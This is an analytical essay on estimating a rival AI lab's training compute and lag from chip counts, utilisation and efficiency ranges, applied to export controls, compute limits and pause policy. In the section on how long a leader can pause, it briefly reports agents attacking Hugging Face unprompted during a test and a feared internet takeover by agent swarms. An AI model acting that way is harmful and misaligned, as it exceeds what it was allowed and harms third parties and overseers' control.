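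A million H100-equivalents is roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The top of the invented rival's range is about twice the bottom, which is realistic for a lab that outsiders know fairly well. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, so the top is 1.75 times the bottom. OpenAI had published its power capacity, so the main uncertainties were what it meant by power and which generations of chip it was using. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI relied on reported cloud spending, and the top of its range is about twice the bottom.

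The 10% to 40% share includes the 17% calculated earlier for GPT-4.5 and allows for labs that concentrate their chips more. The efficiency range runs from about 0.3, Epoch AI's early judgement of DeepSeek, to 4, the value implied by the Institute for Progress's figures for Chinese labs.

### Combining the ranges

The middle of a range like 10% to 40% is 20%, because each end is a factor of 2 away. Taking the middle of every range in this way gives the rival's training compute:

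$$1.02 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 0.335 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \text{ s} \times 0.20 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

Multiplying by the middle efficiency, 1.1, gives an effective compute of $5.9 \times 10^{26}$.

Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $8.4 \times 10^{27}$, a 206-fold span, which is far too wide for a 90% range. The better way is the sum of squares used earlier, with each factor treated as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If factor $i$ has a range from $a_i$ to $b_i$, the top of the combined range is $W$ times the bottom:

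$$W = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\ln\frac{b_i}{a_i}\right)^2} = \exp\sqrt{0.76^2 + 1.39^2 + 0.59^2 + 2.59^2} \approx 22$$

The 90% range for effective compute is therefore $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{27}$. To convert this to months, we can use the Institute for Progress's rate, at which a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months:

$$13 \times \frac{\ln 22}{\ln 16} \approx 14.5 \text{ months}$$

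Knowing the chip count exactly would narrow the estimate by about two weeks, leaving a 20-fold span, or 14 months. The range for this one rival is wider than the spread of lags that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models, which runs from four to 14 months.

| Factor | 90% range | Top divided by bottom | Share of the total squared width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 0.7–1.5 million | 2.1 | 6% |
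| Share of chips in the run | 10–40% | 4 | 20% |
| Utilisation | 25–45% | 1.8 | 4% |
| Relative efficiency | 0.3–4 | 13 | 70% |

### A better range for utilisation

The utilisation range suits pre-training, but leading labs now spend about half of their training compute on reinforcement learning, where Denain and Wu expect chips to reach only 5–20% of peak. If a run splits its FLOP equally between the two stages, the chips spend most of their time on the slower one, and overall utilisation is

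$$u = \frac{2}{1/u_{\text{pre}} + 1/u_{\text{RL}}}$$

This comes to 8% if both stages are at the low end and 28% if both are at the high end, with a middle value of 15%.

The new range widens the combined span from 22-fold to 26-fold, or from 14.5 months to about 15. The middle estimate of training compute changes much more, falling from $5.3 \times 10^{26}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is equivalent to almost four months.

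Suppose the analyst knows that the leader's best model took $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. With the pre-training figure, the rival is between 1.5 months ahead and 13 months behind. With the corrected figure, it is two to 17 months behind. The correction would mostly cancel out if the analyst had estimated the leader's compute from its chips in the same way, because the same mistake would have inflated both estimates.

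### Which factor to narrow first

Training efficiency affects the estimate by far the most, followed by the share of the rival's chips used in the run. The table starts from the corrected ranges and changes one input at a time.

| What the analyst learns | Span of effective compute | Width in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 26-fold | 15.3 |
| The exact chip count | 24-fold | 14.9 |
| The share of chips is at most 25% | 22-fold | 14.5 |
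| The exact utilisation | 21-fold | 14.2 |
| The exact share of chips | 19-fold | 13.9 |
| Efficiency is between 1 and 4 | 11-fold | 11.4 |
| The exact efficiency | 7-fold | 9.3 |

Chips at distant sites are hard to use together for pre-training, so the rival's largest site limits the share of its chips that one run can use. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute model behind the AI Futures Project's scenario, judged that OpenAI was unlikely to have used more than about 100,000 H100s in a single run in 2024, because it had one cluster of that size and rented its other chips from at least three providers. If the invented rival's largest site held 250,000 H100-equivalents, a run could use at most 25% of its chips. Outsiders can estimate the size of such sites. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of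 the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The limit is weaker for reinforcement learning, because copies of the model can generate answers at separate sites.

The low end of the efficiency range comes from comparing labs directly, and the high end comes from the measured lag. The middle value of 1.1 has less support than either end, which a single bell curve hides. An analyst who can't decide between the methods should report two estimates. At an efficiency of 0.3, the rival is about 15 months behind a leader with $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and at 4 it is between three and four months behind.

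A better chip count is more useful when the rival hides its chips. ChinaTalk estimated from the demand for AI that China as a whole has at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, including a training cluster of about 128,000. Allowing for chips in reserve, in transit or waiting between runs raises the total to 2.8 million. If the invented rival's chip count were uncertain by the same factor of five, the combined range would be 16.7 months wide, and learning the exact count would narrow it by almost two months.

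### What the calculation leaves out

The sum of squares assumes that the errors are independent. If they are correlated, each pair of factors adds a term:

$$W = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\, w_i w_j}, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{b_i}{a_i}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between factors $i$ and $j$. A shortage of chips can raise both efficiency and the share of chips in the run. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two factors, the span grows from 26-fold to 44-fold, or nearly 18 months.

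Other correlations narrow the range. If an analyst used the same chip count to estimate the rival's efficiency from its earlier models, a count that was too high will have made the efficiency estimate too low. The two errors partly cancel, and a correlation of −0.5 between them cuts the range to 19-fold. Epoch AI accounts for such correlations by drawing the inputs at random many times. For Anthropic, it draws the 2024 and 2025 spending figures with a correlation of 0.5 because both come from the same news outlet.

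If the analyst calculates efficiency from the measured lag, the chip count cancels out. That method divides the compute ratio $R$ by $G^{L/12}$ to get $r$, so the leader's advantage in effective compute, $R/r$, equals $G^{L/12}$ whatever $R$ was. The estimate only restates the measured lag, and the chip count adds information only if $R$ has changed since the lag was measured.

A rival that finds a new method first can exceed the top of the range until others copy it. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in the best models' capability from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of reasoning models. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. Reasoning improved capability about as much as a tenfold rise in compute would have, whereas the top of the invented rival's range is only about five times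 its middle.

The leaders may also increase their advantage without gaining any chips relative to their rivals. Epoch AI points out that the leaders can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it considered this effect perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Finally, the calculation estimates what a rival could have trained, which may differ from what it releases. In Dean's forecast, the leading company delays its releases in 2027 because its models are worth more to its own researchers. If a released model beats the top of the range, the estimate was wrong. A weak release is much less conclusive, because the rival may have a better model in-house.

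### Large runs that disappointed

GPT-4.5 was less capable than its training compute would suggest. It came out nine months after GPT-4o and used an estimated ten times as much compute, going by the middles of Epoch AI's ranges. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months before GPT-4.5, scores 2.16 at its high setting, and the full o1 scores 2.28.

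Tenfold compute alone should have added about 0.39 units, and nine months of better methods should have added more, but GPT-4.5 gained only 0.32. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, GPT-4.5 was about 0.17 times as efficient as an ordinary model of its date, well below the 0.3 at the bottom of the hypothetical rival's range. Because the compute estimates are uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.8, but even at 0.8 GPT-4.5 would be less efficient than an ordinary model.

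The benchmarks in the index reward reasoning, and OpenAI had not applied its new reasoning methods to GPT-4.5. OpenAI's skill can't explain the result, since the company made o1 at about the same time. An analyst who knew how many chips OpenAI had, what share of them it used for the run, and how its earlier models had turned out would still have overestimated GPT-4.5.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is another disappointing run. After that very large run, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the open model in favour of a closed one. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was, like xAI's two Grok models, inefficient for its size, which would mean the problem is not confined to American labs. A disappointing run can still be useful, since Meta used a much larger model, while it was still training, to help train some of its smaller Llama 4 models.

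A lab's average efficiency is therefore a poor guide to its next model. The estimated efficiency range for a single run should be wider than the range for the lab's average, with most of the extra width at the lower end, because a lab that scales up an unproven recipe can waste most of the compute.

### How published forecasts treat the same uncertainty

The AI Futures Project expects China to stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The leading American project has 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a pooled Chinese one, which gives it a lead of two to three months at the Institute for Progress's rate for converting compute into time. Other causes would therefore have to add only a small gap to match the forecast.

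The forecast also depends on the assumption that neither side is much more efficient than the other. The AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets leak quickly in both directions, because companies hire each other's researchers and read each other's papers. The group thinks that if there is a gap, the United States is probably ahead. It also argues that China's larger pool of talent can't make up for a shortage of chips, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in top-level researchers makes progress only 25 times faster.

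Those are reasonable grounds for doubting that China has better methods of its own, but the argument leaves out distillation. The Chinese project would be three to five months ahead if it were four times as efficient, and seven to nine months behind if it were 0.3 times as efficient.

The AI Futures Project handles uncertainty by making assumptions that favour China. It assumes that the United States enforces its export controls badly, and that China quickly pools almost all of its chips while American firms pool hardly any. If the forecast still shows an American lead, relaxing any of these assumptions makes the lead larger. This works for the number of chips and the share pooled in one project, but none of these assumptions concerns efficiency, the factor with the widest range.

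Dean calls the parts of his forecast on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed", and the part on how labs divide their compute only a best guess. Later evidence suggests that he ranked the parts correctly. He forecast that OpenAI would have 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic 360,000. Epoch AI's estimates are 384,000 and 209,000, so his forecasts were 1.2 and 1.7 times as high.

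The error in the share of compute was much larger. Dean assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs, but Denain and Wu's later figure for final runs comes to about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending. Dean may have included runs that never led to a release, which would explain part of the gap. Despite this error, his compute figure for a single pre-training run, $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, falls within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5.

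Epoch AI forecasts how many notable models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. Its 80% intervals cover uncertainty in hardware prices, the length of training runs and how compute is divided among models. Its conservative scenario gives about 10 such models by 2027, and its aggressive scenario gives about 80. Reporting the intervals and scenarios separately shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the inputs and how much from the choice of scenario.

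### Judging someone else's estimate

These checks need only the published estimate and its sources. The sizes in months use the Institute for Progress's rate.

1. Find the unit behind the chip count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each region's share of the world's AI compute, notes that China has about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because its chips use more power for the same work. Mixing up the two is worth about four months.
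2. Look for the share of chips that goes to one run. If the estimate leaves it out, it has probably used every chip. Compared with a 20% share, that overstates training compute fivefold, or by seven and a half months.
3. Check what "utilisation" means. ChinaTalk uses 80% for training, which appears to be the share of chip-hours in use. Anyone who read it as the share of peak speed would put training compute far too high.
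4. Ask where the efficiency figure comes from. An estimate that never mentions efficiency has set it to 1. One that took it from the measured lag hasn't learned anything from the chips.
5. See whether the sources are independent. Europe 2031 draws heavily on Dean's forecast, so agreement between them counts as one piece of evidence. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a narrow range that comes from comparing two methods. Each method is much less certain than that.
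6. Look at how the author combined the ranges. Multiplying all the extremes makes the result too wide. Giving a range only for the chips makes it too narrow, less than four months for the invented rival instead of 15.
7. Check the rate that turns compute into months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16- to 60-fold a year, which would make the rival's 26-fold span 14 months wide or just under 10. Those are catch-up rates, so they can't show whether a rival will take the lead.
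8. Work out which released model would prove the estimate wrong. If no plausible result would, the range is too wide to help anyone choose a policy.

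## Using the estimate in export controls, compute limits and worst-case plans

Governments use chip-based estimates to decide on export controls, set compute limits in agreements, and plan against a rival whose best models they can't test. A range 15 months wide matters least for export controls and most for worst-case plans.

### Export controls

Lennart Heim, who studies the role of computing power in AI policy, argued for the controls in a RAND commentary in spring 2025. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that this would not mean the controls had failed. He compared chips to factory equipment. A company with one factory can make a flagship product, but a competitor with ten can make far more, spread its costs and try out other designs. A country short of chips can likewise train a competitive model, but it can't run as many copies or support as many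 leading labs. Heim put the American advantage in total compute at roughly tenfold, although the shares in his chart, 77% and 12%, give a little over sixfold.

Chinese models did not catch up in 2025, so his forecast was too early. His argument about capacity still holds, and it barely depends on training efficiency, because the number of copies of a model a country can run rises in proportion to its chips.

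Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, sets out the opposing case. The Chinese startup 01.AI reportedly trained its Yi-Lightning model for 3 million dollars, compared with an estimated 80 to 100 million for GPT-4. If better algorithms and data can save that much, Chinese labs could reach advanced capabilities with the chips they already have. Hampton adds that efficiency gains weaken export controls if the United States wants to keep China from reaching certain capabilities at all, not just to keep it behind.

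The Financial Times reported Yi-Lightning's 30-fold saving about 20 months after GPT-4's release. That works out to about 7.7-fold a year, an ordinary rate of catch-up progress.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned Hampton's distinction into a model before he wrote. A lab that invests $i$ dollars in training compute gets performance

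$$p = f(i)$$

where $f$ combines the price of chips with the efficiency of algorithms, and rises every year. This has two consequences. Under the access effect, a given $p$ takes a smaller investment each year, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given $i$ buys a higher $p$ each year, so the richest labs move ahead as well. Pilz and his co-authors adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where Tucker and colleagues had applied them to training data.

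Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. This fall in the cost of reaching a given capability is the access effect. Anyone who already had 1,000 dollars to spend in 2017 could train a much better model by 2021. On the capability scale used earlier, if every lab becomes $g$ times as efficient, each gains $k \ln g$ and the gaps between labs stay the same.

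Pilz and colleagues point out that a performance ceiling lets smaller labs catch up, since the leader gains little from going further. The gap widens when labs keep their methods secret or raise their spending faster than others. Even a lasting lead may give little protection. For example, a better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

Researchers disagree about whether the controls also slow a rival's efficiency gains. Barnett doubts it, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on American and Chinese AI, argues that better algorithms multiply compute but can't replace it, and that finding them takes compute too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but the point about multiplication follows from the formula. If stricter enforcement halves the chips a rival can use, its effective compute also halves, whatever its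 training efficiency. An official can therefore estimate the effect of a tighter control without knowing whether the rival's efficiency relative to the leader is 0.3 or 4. In this case, the rival would be delayed by about three months, at the Institute for Progress's rate, and could run half as many copies. The delay would be shorter if the shortage drove the rival to distil more, and longer if its best methods worked worse with less compute.

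The same uncertainty matters much more to a government that wants to keep a rival below a fixed level of capability. If efficiency is 4 rather than 0.3, the rival crosses that level about a year earlier. Hampton suggested using the $10^{26}$ FLOP reporting threshold in the American executive order of October 2023 as a stand-in for a dangerous level. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would match a $10^{26}$ FLOP run using 2023 methods after 18 months if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, and after 3.1 years at 3-fold. Both periods are over by the end of 2026. At either rate, controls meant to keep China below that level would have failed by now, though controls meant to keep it behind could still be working.

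Enforcement has a measurable effect on chip supply. 80,000 Hours reports that Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict its chip shipments. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to the same report. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. The chip count is the term in the formula that a foreign government can change most directly.

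The controls also have drawbacks that no compute estimate includes. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the main one as the risk that Beijing will restrict exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Critics cited by Hampton add that the controls push China to build its own supply chain and cause American chip firms to lose their Chinese customers.

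### A fixed limit on training compute

An agreement between governments could instead limit how much compute anyone may use to train a single model. A fixed limit in FLOP would permit a more capable model every year. For a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the table gives the compute that a lab would have needed in the agreement's first year to match the best legal model in later years.

| Years after the agreement | Efficiency improves 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
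|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 1 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 2 | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $9 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| 3 | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{28}$ |
| 5 | $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{27}$ | $10^{30}$ |

GPT-4.5 probably took about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. If the limit had come into force when OpenAI released the model in early 2025, legal runs would have matched its effective compute after about 16 months with training efficiency improving 10-fold a year, or after 2.8 years at 3-fold a year.

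The rate would probably change during the agreement. It could be 10-fold or more while labs can still learn from stronger models built before the limit, and 2-fold or less once legal models have matched them. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with reasoning models, which a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP would not have prevented.

One remedy is to lower the limit every year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed this in a 2023 essay in TIME that called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute, moving down as algorithms improve. To hold the permitted capability steady when efficiency improves $g$-fold a year, the limit after $t$ years has to be

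$$F(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{g^{\,t}}$$

After three years, the limit would be $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP if it fell 3-fold a year and $10^{22}$ if it fell 10-fold a year. Negotiators would have to choose the rate in advance, and published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold. If they lowered the limit 3-fold a year while efficiency improved 10-fold, after three years it would allow 37 times more effective compute than intended. If the two rates were reversed, the limit would be 37 times stricter than intended and would block a lot of harmless work.

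A falling limit is also harder to monitor. At 33% utilisation, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP keeps about 3,900 H100s busy for 90 days, and inspectors might find a cluster of that size. A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP needs only four H100s for the same period. Barnett warns that as dangerous capabilities take less compute, nations may be unable to monitor all the compute that matters. He describes limits at about this scale, such as a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP a month, or a cap of five H100s per actor, enforced by a registry of chips and a way to verify their location.

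Even such strict caps would let much of the research continue, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's count needed no more than eight H100s. He concludes that an agreement would have to combine caps with other measures, such as laws on the research itself. But experiments are getting larger, so a cap of about 1,000 H100s, still far below what frontier developers used in 2025, may slow algorithmic progress by 2028.

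A chip count can't show whether a country is complying with any of these limits. A million H100-equivalents at 33% utilisation perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about eight and a half hours, so a country with a large stock could break the limit in a few days with a small share of its chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, because other countries could not detect those from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre that is training a model looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, says that the technology to verify a Chinese halt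 with confidence does not yet exist.

Limits on the speed of AI development don't need a FLOP number. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that American law require a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already applies 14 days to its own frontier models, with an exception for safety work. Better algorithms don't weaken a waiting period as they do a FLOP limit. But checking compliance takes inspectors inside the company, which an American law can require of American firms but not Chinese ones.

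### Planning for the worst case

If two governments stop talking and neither can inspect the other's labs, each has to plan from its own estimate. A cautious planner then has a reason to use the top of the range, since underrating the rival seems to be the worst mistake. For the invented rival with a million H100-equivalents, the middle estimate puts it nine or ten months behind a leader that used $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and the top of the 90% range puts it two months behind. A planner who multiplies the high ends of all the factors gets $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP of effective compute, which would put the rival four and a half months ahead. On the same assumptions, the chance of effective compute that high is about 1 in 700.

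Overestimating a rival makes caution look too risky. Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. That pressure depends on how close people believe the rival to be, so an inflated estimate is enough to produce it. The rival can see the leader speed up and may speed up in response. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models such a race with two players. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

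Overestimates can also discredit policies that work. After DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that China had caught up and that the export controls had failed, although Chinese models still trailed by months.

Underestimating a rival leaves less time to prepare than planned. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of the largest spenders and then spread, and Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on the time in between. Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a hostile government will have a similar model in nine months, other software makers have nine months to do the same. A plan that assumes nine months fails badly if the true figure is two. A leader that underestimates its rival might also pause for longer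 than its lead lasts.

It makes sense to use different parts of the range for different decisions, because a wrong estimate does more harm in some than in others. A government that assumes a short lag when scheduling defensive work loses little if it is wrong, because the bugs needed fixing anyway. If it assumes the same short lag when deciding whether its labs have time for safety tests, it may help start the race it fears. The middle of the range is a better guide for that decision, together with regular tests of the rival's released models.

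### How long a leader can pause

The size of the American lead became a central question in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making models safe.

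Amodei also accepted a limit on how far democracies can slow down alone. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports Amodei's view that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk. A year's delay uses up twelve months of lead, whether the leader stops for one year or works at half speed for two. The measured lead of 6.5 months would not cover that delay. The 13-month lead expected from compute alone would just cover it, but neither would cover a two-year delay. Amodei wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

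The right figure depends on how far Chinese labs can go without new American models to learn from. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs could still distil the existing American models and might match them in six or seven months. Distillation alone would not take them past those models, and on compute alone they would need about 13 months to catch up. The limit on how long a full stop could last probably lies between the two figures, because a lab can distil a strong model and then improve the result with its own reinforcement learning.

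Slowing down by giving up compute costs less than many people expect, since each step in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. If the lead is $L$ months and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, American labs could give up a share of

$$1 - 13^{-L/12}$$

of their training compute before their next models were only level with China's.

| Assumed lead (months) | Where the figure comes from | Share of compute American labs could give up |
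|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top of the invented rival's range | 35% |
| 6.5 | Measured gap | 75% |
| 9 | Measured gap plus unreleased models | 85% |
| 13 | Compute alone | 94% |

Even with the shortest lead, labs could give up a third of their compute. The formula assumes that Chinese efficiency would stay the same, and it leaves out the research that the lost compute would have supported. According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, and longer delays before release would use up less because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from.

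Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches the same conclusion with different numbers. It estimates that America's tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, and concludes that the cost of safety rules is too small to matter. At 13-fold yearly growth, a tenfold advantage is worth under 11 months, which weakens the argument, though a modest delay still fits within the lead. MTS Live's *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since the need for an agreement depends on the belief that China might overtake it.

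Amodei wants to widen the American lead while slowing down, through tighter chip controls, better security and action against distillation. Anthropic's paper from May set a goal of a lead of 12 to 24 months. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, American labs need 13 times their rivals' effective compute to lead by 12 months and 169 times to lead by 24. They have about 16 times the raw compute, but Chinese labs' higher measured efficiency reduces the effective ratio to about 4. Ending distillation might be enough to reach the lower goal if distillation explains all of the Chinese efficiency advantage. Even then, the upper goal would take a raw compute ratio about ten times today's, unless AI that does its own research makes the leaders' advantage grow by itself, as Anthropic expects.

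The American government has rejected the call to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that President Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had put the lead at "six to nine months", so that "every month counts". This argument is strongest if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a rival that took the lead then might keep it for good. On this view, a short lead and an uncertain estimate of it are both reasons not to slow down. But the administration has not always acted as if every month counted. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and Sacks pushed to loosen limits on the company's sales abroad.

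In Beijing, officials called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. In the published replies, officials dispute American motives but give no Chinese estimate of the gap. China has serious grounds to object, because Amodei's plan asks it to join a safety agreement while the United States works to keep it further behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In the KU Leuven model, as The New Indian Express describes it, a laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and a smaller supply of chips does not have that effect.

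In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei responds to the risk of falling behind by arguing for slower AI development, not a halt, because he considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has since delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead. The United States loses less of its lead than that as long as OpenAI and Google continue.
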